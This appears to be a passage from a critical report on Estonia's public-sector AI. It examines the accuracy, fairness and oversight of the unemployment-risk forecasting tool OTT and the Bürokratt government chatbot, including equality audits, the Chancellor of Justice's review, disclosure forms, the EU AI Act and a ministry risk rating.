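An accuracy of 95% is much harder to reach if more people are at risk. On Allan's test cases, a model with that accuracy could make no more than 2,567 mistakes. Even with no false alarms, it would have to find over half of the long-term unemployed, and none of the three models came close. For a six-month job forecast, where the two outcomes are probably more evenly balanced, 95% would be even more impressive. Nõmmik, drawing on earlier research, puts the average accuracy of such tools in employment services at around 70%. OTT may be much better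 than other countries' tools, but the 95% figure is weak evidence of this because it comes from a company's case study, which doesn't define it.

The 98% figure for OTT2 has even less support. The OECD entry's summary presents it as an achievement, but the main text describes it as an expectation that the 2026 pilot is testing. Even if the pilot confirms it, comparing OTT2 with the first version may be unfair, because a forecast that takes in several months of later events is easier to get right than one made on day 35.

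Because OTT gives probabilities, the Fund could publish a more useful check by reporting whether about 36% of the people to whom OTT gave a 36% chance of finding work found it. For the pilot, the most important number is how many people in the lowest-risk fifth are still unemployed six months later.

### Does OTT predict better than counsellors?

Two Fund employees told Nõmmik that comparisons had shown OTT to be more precise than the counsellors. The thesis gives no figures and does not describe how the comparisons were made.

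The claim is plausible, because a counsellor with 300 clients cannot remember what happened to thousands of earlier ones, and research Nõmmik cites from other countries often found statistical profiling more effective than staff at assigning people to the right support. But counsellors have some information that the records lack. Allan's data, for instance, contained nothing on motivation or self-confidence, which may come up in conversation. *Augmenting public sector data-driven decision support systems with expert knowledge*, another University of Tartu thesis, added knowledge from caseworkers and data scientists to OTT's model and found some evidence that this improved its predictions for new cases.

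For a fair comparison, counsellors would have to estimate the same clients' chances on the same day as OTT, before seeing its forecast. Their existing feedback would be unsuitable if they write it after seeing the forecast. The Fund would also have to account for the help that clients receive, because if a counsellor correctly judges that somebody is at high risk and then finds them a job, that judgement will look wrong in the statistics.

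### Counsellors' trust and use

Nortal's account of the first year quotes Leinuste as saying that the Fund was "very satisfied with the tool". But according to her slides from October 2021, the Fund began holding seminars six months after the launch to learn how counsellors used OTT day to day, and found that their knowledge was patchy and the user manual was not enough.

Nõmmik interviewed eight experts in spring 2023, most of them from the Fund or the University of Tartu. One described early use as "rather chaotic and small". The Fund had not involved counsellors in the design, and many first encountered OTT when they already had to use it with clients. They did not see how it would help them, and some feared it would replace them. The Fund's earlier AI tool, which has matched jobseekers with vacancies since 2018, raised the same fear but became popular. It saved counsellors a tedious search,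 whereas OTT offered a second opinion on something they probably thought they could judge themselves.

According to the OECD, experienced counsellors used the first version of OTT less than newer counsellors did. This fits Nortal's report that mentors valued it as an aid for inexperienced colleagues. For OTT2, the Fund interviewed counsellors from the start and asked for their comments as the design progressed.

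The most detailed study of counsellors' views is by Weitz and colleagues, who spent a day with two employment consultants and three case managers. All five worked in one department of the Fund and had three to five years' experience. They trusted OTT, partly because they trusted its developers and partly because its forecasts mostly agreed with their own views. But they did not understand how it produced its forecasts, and they rarely used them when talking to clients. One said she would not bring up a prediction in a meeting if she could not explain the reasons for it.

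Counsellors' agreement with a forecast is a weak reason to trust it, because a forecast helps most when it leads a counsellor to reconsider someone they had misjudged. If counsellors disregard the forecasts that surprise them, OTT will change little, however accurate it is.

When the researchers asked the counsellors to design something better, both groups chose to address users' difficulty in interpreting OTT's output. They wanted short written explanations that open on request, suggestions they could copy into the action plan with one click, and a way to add what they knew about the client. They did not want more charts. Some said they understood OTT better after the workshop and expected to use it more. Five people from one department cannot represent the whole Fund, but their difficulty matches what the Fund had found in its own seminars.

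### Whether OTT shortens unemployment

None of these sources contains a study showing that people find work sooner because of OTT. The closest figure is a hypothetical one in Nortal's account of the first year, which estimates that Estonia would save up to about 3.8% of its annual expenditure if OTT reduced average unemployment by one day. The company's later case study reports this as an actual saving ("were saved").

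Even the hypothetical version is doubtful. Neither Nortal nor the OECD explains which expenditure it refers to. If spending rises in line with the time people are unemployed, one day is worth 3.8% only if the average period of unemployment is about 26 days. In Allan's data, the tenth of people who were unemployed for at least 360 days would bring the average to almost 38 days even if everybody else had found a job at once. One day would then be worth less than 3%, and the real figure would be lower because the others also spent time unemployed.

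Better forecasts help people find work only if counsellors act differently because of them and the extra help works. OTT ranks people by their risk, not by how much they would gain from help, and those at highest risk may not be the ones whom counselling helps most. Somebody at moderate risk might need only a short course, while somebody at very high risk might have problems that no course will solve. The Fund has a separate tool, MALLE, for estimating how its services affect people's chances of work. Low-risk clients may also lose something when counsellors shift their attention to others, which would reduce any overall gain.

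OTT could look less accurate if it succeeds in helping people find work. If it predicts that a person will probably stay unemployed, and a counsellor then helps them get a job, the forecast counts as an error.

The Fund could measure the tool's effect by showing forecasts to only some counsellors, chosen at random, and comparing how long the two groups' clients stay unemployed. The 2020 pilot in five offices might have allowed a rougher comparison with the other offices, although the pandemic would have complicated it. The Fund could also measure the effect in the 2026 pilot if it keeps mandatory counselling for a random part of the low-risk group and follows the high-risk clients as well. The OECD's July 2026 entry mentions no such comparison group and gives no results.

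## Reviews of bias, transparency and public accountability

In November 2024, Estonia's Gender Equality and Equal Treatment Commissioner's Office completed an audit of discrimination and bias in public-sector algorithms. The audit was part of EquiTech, an EU project whose partners included Lithuania's equality ombudsperson, Tallinn University of Technology and the ministry then in charge of Bürokratt.

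The auditors relied on documents, interviews and written questions. They did not run test cases through any system or compare its results for different groups of people. They first held three discussions with senior staff from the ministry, the university and a research group called Next Gen Digital State, asking whether the systems left room for biased decisions and whether anyone knew of an example. They then sent the bodies responsible for three systems 15 questions about the data, the methods for detecting bias, the definition of fairness, whether people learned that AI had supported a decision, and whether they could dispute it.

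Only three experts took part, all with close ties to AI projects in government. The ministry and the university were also partners in the audit, so the auditors were interviewing some of their own colleagues.

Bürokratt, OTT and the automated border gates were chosen because all three were in live use, handled a lot of data and could do harm if they discriminated.

| System | Checks for bias | Are people told about the AI? |
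|---|---|---|
| Bürokratt | No dedicated tests, equality impact assessment or common definition of fairness; each agency is responsible for its own chatbot | Yes, users can see whether a person or a machine is answering |
| OTT | No dedicated tests, guidelines or equality impact assessment | No mechanism for telling a jobseeker that AI supported a decision |
| Border gates | Assumed to be none | Assumed to be no mechanism |

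The last row contains assumptions because the Interior Ministry could not answer the questions. It was still working out which of its AI systems were high-risk. The gates, in use at Tallinn Airport and some border points since 2020, compare a traveller's face with the photograph stored in their passport. A useful test would compare how often the gates wrongly reject travellers of different ages, sexes and skin colours. People in wheelchairs or with prams are treated differently because they cannot use the gates and have to queue for an officer.

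The subject of bias was new to the experts, who said that no discrimination could occur in their systems. According to the EquiTech audit, they took automated decision-making to mean only the final decision and overlooked the algorithms that shape earlier steps.

The auditors wrote that Estonian agencies did not typically use fully automated decision systems yet, but they overlooked the Unemployment Insurance Fund, which already automates many benefit decisions. The fund's system follows fixed rules and may not count as AI, but such rules can also disadvantage a group. For example, a rule that rewards unbroken employment would tend to hurt parents who have taken time off.

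### "A human decides"

The Fund's department for jobseekers, which owns OTT, told the auditors that it had found no case of discrimination. It said this was because a counsellor makes the final decision and can correct any bias in the forecast.

This protection can fail through automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's output because it seems accurate and objective. A counsellor with 20 minutes for a client has little time to question a forecast. However, the counsellors whom Weitz and colleagues met rarely used OTT's forecasts when talking to clients, although they trusted OTT. Experienced staff also used the first version less than newcomers did. Over-reliance is therefore most likely among new counsellors, who have the least experience to help them judge a forecast.

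Even a sceptical counsellor would struggle to notice discrimination. If OTT consistently underestimated the chances of women over 50 finding work, each forecast would still look reasonable on its own, because a counsellor might see only a handful of these women in a week and some of them would not find work. The pattern would appear only in the records of thousands of people.

The Fund has those records and could check how many of the people who found work within six months had been given a poor chance by OTT. If the share were 30% among older people and 10% among younger ones, OTT would be underrating older jobseekers. The Fund could repeat the comparison for men and women, and for people with different first languages. Until someone does this, the absence of known cases is weak evidence of fairness, especially as jobseekers who do not know about a forecast are unlikely to complain about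 it.

There is reason to check the Fund's AI tools for bias. The EquiTech audit lists gender among their data, and OTT also uses language skills. Language skills affect a person's chances of getting a job, but in Estonia they are also closely tied to ethnic background. The auditors call this problem proxy discrimination, in which a variable that looks neutral stands in for a protected characteristic.

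The Fund planned to show forecasts to jobseekers as well as counsellors, but dropped the idea because of ethical concerns, data protection law and the risk of discouraging people. The last worry is reasonable, since someone who reads that their chance of finding work is "very low" may stop looking. But the Fund could tell people that a forecast exists and explain the main factors without volunteering the percentage. The auditors also asked what would happen if a jobseeker demanded the forecast and challenged the resulting decision in court. The Fund would then have to explain how OTT works and what part it played in the decision.

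A jobseeker who believed that OTT had discriminated against them because of age or disability also could not rely on Estonia's Equal Treatment Act, which does not cover those grounds in public services. The constitution bans discrimination more broadly, but the auditors say that in practice such cases do not succeed without a specific law to support them.

### Bürokratt after the language model

The auditors rated the risk of bias in Bürokratt as "very low". At the time, the chatbots mostly returned answers that staff had written in advance, and they made no decisions about anyone.

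The auditors concluded that the chatbots' trouble with dialect and slang did not lead to biased output, which was a little generous even for the old version. The stored answers may have been neutral, but if a chatbot understands standard Estonian better than a regional dialect, speakers of the dialect will get the right answer less often.

The rating should not be applied to the version with a large language model, which writes a new answer each time from passages it retrieves. Its answer may change with the wording of the question, so a person who writes fluent Estonian could get fuller advice than one who makes mistakes. The auditors warned that language models can reproduce biases from their training data, and said that a monitoring system would accompany their use. An agency could test for this quite cheaply by asking the same question in several dialects, with and without grammatical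 errors, and having staff compare the answers.

The project returned to Bürokratt a year later. *Report of the Testing the Public ADM Systems in Estonia* (2025), from the Gender Equality and Equal Treatment Commissioner's Office, describes how three public-sector teams tried a new method, guidance and worksheet for managing the risk of bias. One team, at the Foreign Ministry, was preparing a language-model version of Bürokratt to answer questions about Estonia's missions abroad. The other two worked on a tool for comparing grant applicants' business plans and a tool that forecasts whether a company is viable.

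The Foreign Ministry's team filled in the worksheet with the chatbot's developers in about half a working day. The project manager at the agricultural agency, working largely alone, needed 17 to 18 hours for the grants tool. Both teams found the materials useful but hard to follow in places. The chatbot team struggled most with the step in which users score each risk and decide how much of it they can accept. The team considered any risk of misinformation unacceptable in principle, and felt much the same about unequal treatment.

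RIA, by contrast, rates the likelihood of wrong information from Bürokratt as medium. Any language model can give a wrong answer, so an agency that tolerates none would have to limit the chatbot to approved text or have staff check its answers. An agency that does neither accepts some risk, and with the worksheet it at least has to decide how much. The EquiTech follow-up tested the worksheet rather than the chatbot, so it gives no error rate.

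Sven Nyholm, a professor of the ethics of AI in Munich, objects to such chatbots on other grounds. He told the BBC that public administration requires accountability and that a chatbot cannot be accountable for what it does. According to Eesti Elu's *Is Estonia's new AI the future of public administration?*, Kai Kallas of RIA replied that a customer support agent takes over when Bürokratt cannot answer. This helps with questions the chatbot identifies as too hard, but not when a person acts on a confident wrong answer. The agency that owns the chatbot has to be responsible for those answers.

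### People who do not speak Estonian

In 2024 the EquiTech audit described Bürokratt's target group as everyone in Estonia who could communicate in Estonian. A second version was supposed to add English and Ukrainian in 2025. The experts wanted English added as soon as possible because foreigners have more trouble than locals dealing with the state. They said Estonians who have lived abroad for a long time also need extra help.

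RIA still mentions only Estonian. The newer chatbots may well understand questions in English and Russian, since language models usually can, but that does not mean an agency offers those languages or checks the answers in them. Russian, the country's largest minority language, was part of Velsberg's original plan but was missing from the 2025 plan.

The auditors treated language as a matter of access, separate from their rating of bias. The distinction means little to users, because a service that works properly only in Estonian most helps the people who already find the state easiest to deal with.

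### The Chancellor of Justice visits the Fund

Ülle Madise, the Chancellor of Justice, has also reviewed OTT. She is an independent official outside the government who checks whether public bodies respect people's rights. Her letter to the Fund about OTT, dated 7 May 2025, came out of a wider inquiry into AI in public services.

Madise's advisers first visited the Fund in June 2024 to learn how the model worked. She then went with them to its offices in Põlva in October and in the Tõnismäe district of Tallinn in December. They watched ten counsellors advise 18 people, some by phone or video.

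The Chancellor of Justice (Õiguskantsler) concluded that OTT did not violate clients' fundamental rights, mainly because a counsellor always made the final decision. Her advisers saw no sign of discrimination or excessive use of data. She also noted that in March 2023 the Fund had completed the data protection impact assessment that the law requires for this kind of profiling.

Madise's visits are better evidence of how counsellors behave than of whether the forecasts are fair. By watching 18 people, she could notice a counsellor who reads out a score and refuses to discuss it, but not a model that underrates one group by a few percentage points. She also found that OTT uses no "special categories" of personal data. In EU law these include health and ethnic origin, but not gender or age, so her finding does not show whether OTT treats men and women, or young and old, alike.

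Madise was more critical of what the Fund tells jobseekers. The data protection terms on its website did explain how it uses the forecasts, which is more than the equality auditors' account suggests, but few people read such terms. She wrote that people have a right to know when AI processes their data, what part it plays in a decision and how to challenge the result. She asked the Fund to make the information about OTT more precise and recommended repeating it in the website's section for jobseekers. People could then think more carefully about what they put in their registration form, and the forecast would fit them better. The letter sets no deadline, and it is unclear whether the Fund replied or changed the website.

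### What agencies disclose on the forms

The digital ministry's main tool for transparency is the algorithm overview form, introduced in December 2024. It has 25 fields and should take no more than an hour to complete. The ministry asked agencies to submit forms by 14 February 2025 for the algorithms they already used, and to add new algorithms as they came into use.

Agencies should use the form to describe any algorithm, not only AI, that may affect people's rights or duties, including systems that issue decisions automatically, support an official's decision or sort people into categories. OTT clearly qualifies. The ministry also wants forms for chatbots and for language models that officials regularly use to write memos.

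RIA's completed form for Bürokratt, *Algoritmi kasutuse ülevaade*, is informative about the chatbot's purpose, data sources and developers. It also discloses that outdated source material may cause wrong answers and that agency employees' contact details may have slipped into the data from public websites. RIA planned to deal with both problems through its automatic data-collection program. Bürokratt did not use the state's data tracker, which lets people see how agencies use their personal data, although the equality auditors had listed data tracking among the chatbot's upcoming features.

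Some of RIA's answers on the form lack detail. In the field for the number of users, RIA gives the number of agencies but not of people. It confirms that it has assessed Bürokratt's effect on data protection but doesn't link to the assessment. It says only that it judges the risk of unequal treatment to be low. This is partly because of the form's design. The form lists unequal treatment as an example of possible harm but has no question about whether anyone has tested for it, so an agency can fill in every field without having compared results for two groups of people.

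The ministry promised to publish the forms on its web page of AI use cases and to turn that page into a full register of public-sector algorithms "in the near future". It is unclear whether it has done so. The National Audit Office of Estonia found the ministry's existing list of AI solutions years out of date, which is not an encouraging precedent. Someone would need to press agencies for updates to a register, and the form mentions no penalty for failing to send one.

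### The EU AI Act

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on uses it classes as high-risk. These include recruiting and selecting people for jobs, and judging whether somebody is eligible for essential public benefits and services. The Õiguskantsler told the Fund that it would have to meet the Act's requirements if OTT began to make automated decisions, and pointed to the recruitment category.

This reading is debatable. OTT does not select candidates for employers, so it fits the recruitment category poorly. A system can also count as high-risk without making the final decision. The Act exempts some listed systems that only do preparatory work, but not if they profile people, and Madise herself describes OTT as profiling. The classification therefore depends mainly on whether the Fund's use of OTT is on the list. It probably isn't when OTT only informs a counsellor. The pilot planned for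 2026 would no longer require the lowest-risk jobseekers to attend counselling. That use comes closer to the public services category, because the forecast would help determine who gets a counsellor's time.

The high-risk duties probably do not bind the Fund yet in any case. The Act as adopted in 2024 applied most of them from August 2026, but gave public authorities until August 2030 for systems already in use, unless their design changed significantly. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the 2026 date, to December 2027 at the latest for uses of this kind.

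Bürokratt provides information and has no role in official decisions, so its main duty under the Act is much lighter. Since August 2026, the Act has required chatbots to make clear to people that they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. Bürokratt seems to have already done this in 2024.

The equality auditors wanted Estonian law to go further than the Act and cover the whole process that leads to a decision. A draft equality law would have required public authorities to make sure their algorithms respected equal treatment. The EquiTech audit found the wording too abstract because it did not specify whether an agency had to check its data, manage risks or commission audits.

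### Who has a say in Bürokratt

In a 2026 master's thesis, Ana França examined how democratically Estonia governs Bürokratt. França used a theory called democratic anchorage, which holds that a network of public and private bodies is legitimate if it has firm ties to elected politicians, the members of the participating organisations, the citizens affected, and democratic rules. França looked for evidence of each tie in strategies, web pages, technical reports, academic studies and newspaper articles from 2020 to 2025. The thesis reportedly covers 18 documents, with 257 excerpts in the final round of coding.

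Bürokratt's strongest ties were to elected politicians. Ministers sponsored it, and national AI strategies set its direction. Other organisations appeared mostly as contractors or as agencies adopting the software, and rarely as representatives of members. The documents described citizens throughout as users who would benefit from better services, but França found little sign that citizens could influence or contest how the system was run. The documents referred to openness and rights but set out no procedures for public debate or objections.

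RIA publishes Bürokratt's code and work plans online, where programmers can inspect them, and users can rate a chat when it ends. Neither gives citizens a say in decisions such as whether the state should add Russian before it builds agents that file applications.

Documents can show how the state presents Bürokratt and which procedures it has written down, but not what happened in unminuted meetings, whether a user's complaint led RIA to change something, or what most Estonians think of the chatbots. Official texts also tend to be favorable to services and contain little about disputes, so citizens may have had somewhat more influence than the thesis could detect. Interviews with RIA's staff and a survey of users would help to find out. But if no public document explains how a citizen can object, that is a problem regardless of what happens inside the agency.

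### The yellow rating

Teige (2026) reported in *Estonia Warns Families About DeepSeek* that on 23 November 2026 Liisa-Ly Pakosta, who heads the digital ministry, advised families and companies against using the Chinese services DeepSeek and Qwen and a lesser-known platform called Botastico. Her ministry had just released assessments of 14 AI and cloud services, including Bürokratt, which received a yellow rating.

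The ratings work like a traffic light, according to nra.lv's *Tieslietu ministrija Igaunijā rekomendē izdzēst šīs trīs aplikācijas no telefona* (2026), a Latvian news report. Green means that an application is safe, yellow that users should check what data they are about to enter, because the data may, for example, leave the European Union, and red that the risk is very high. The ministry rated DeepSeek red because it processes data in China, has no independent certificates of compliance and carries documented risks of censorship. Botastico was rated red because the reviewers could not establish which security measures were in place.

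The press reports give no specific reason for Bürokratt's rating. The definition of yellow suggests that the concern was data rather than wrong or biased answers. Users log in only after a human has taken over, but they can type a personal identification code or a medical problem into the chat from the start, and the anonymiser had still not launched in late 2025. If the model runs on a foreign company's servers, those details could leave the country. This explanation is likely but unconfirmed, and the ministry could settle the matter by stating which model each agency's chatbot uses and where it runs.
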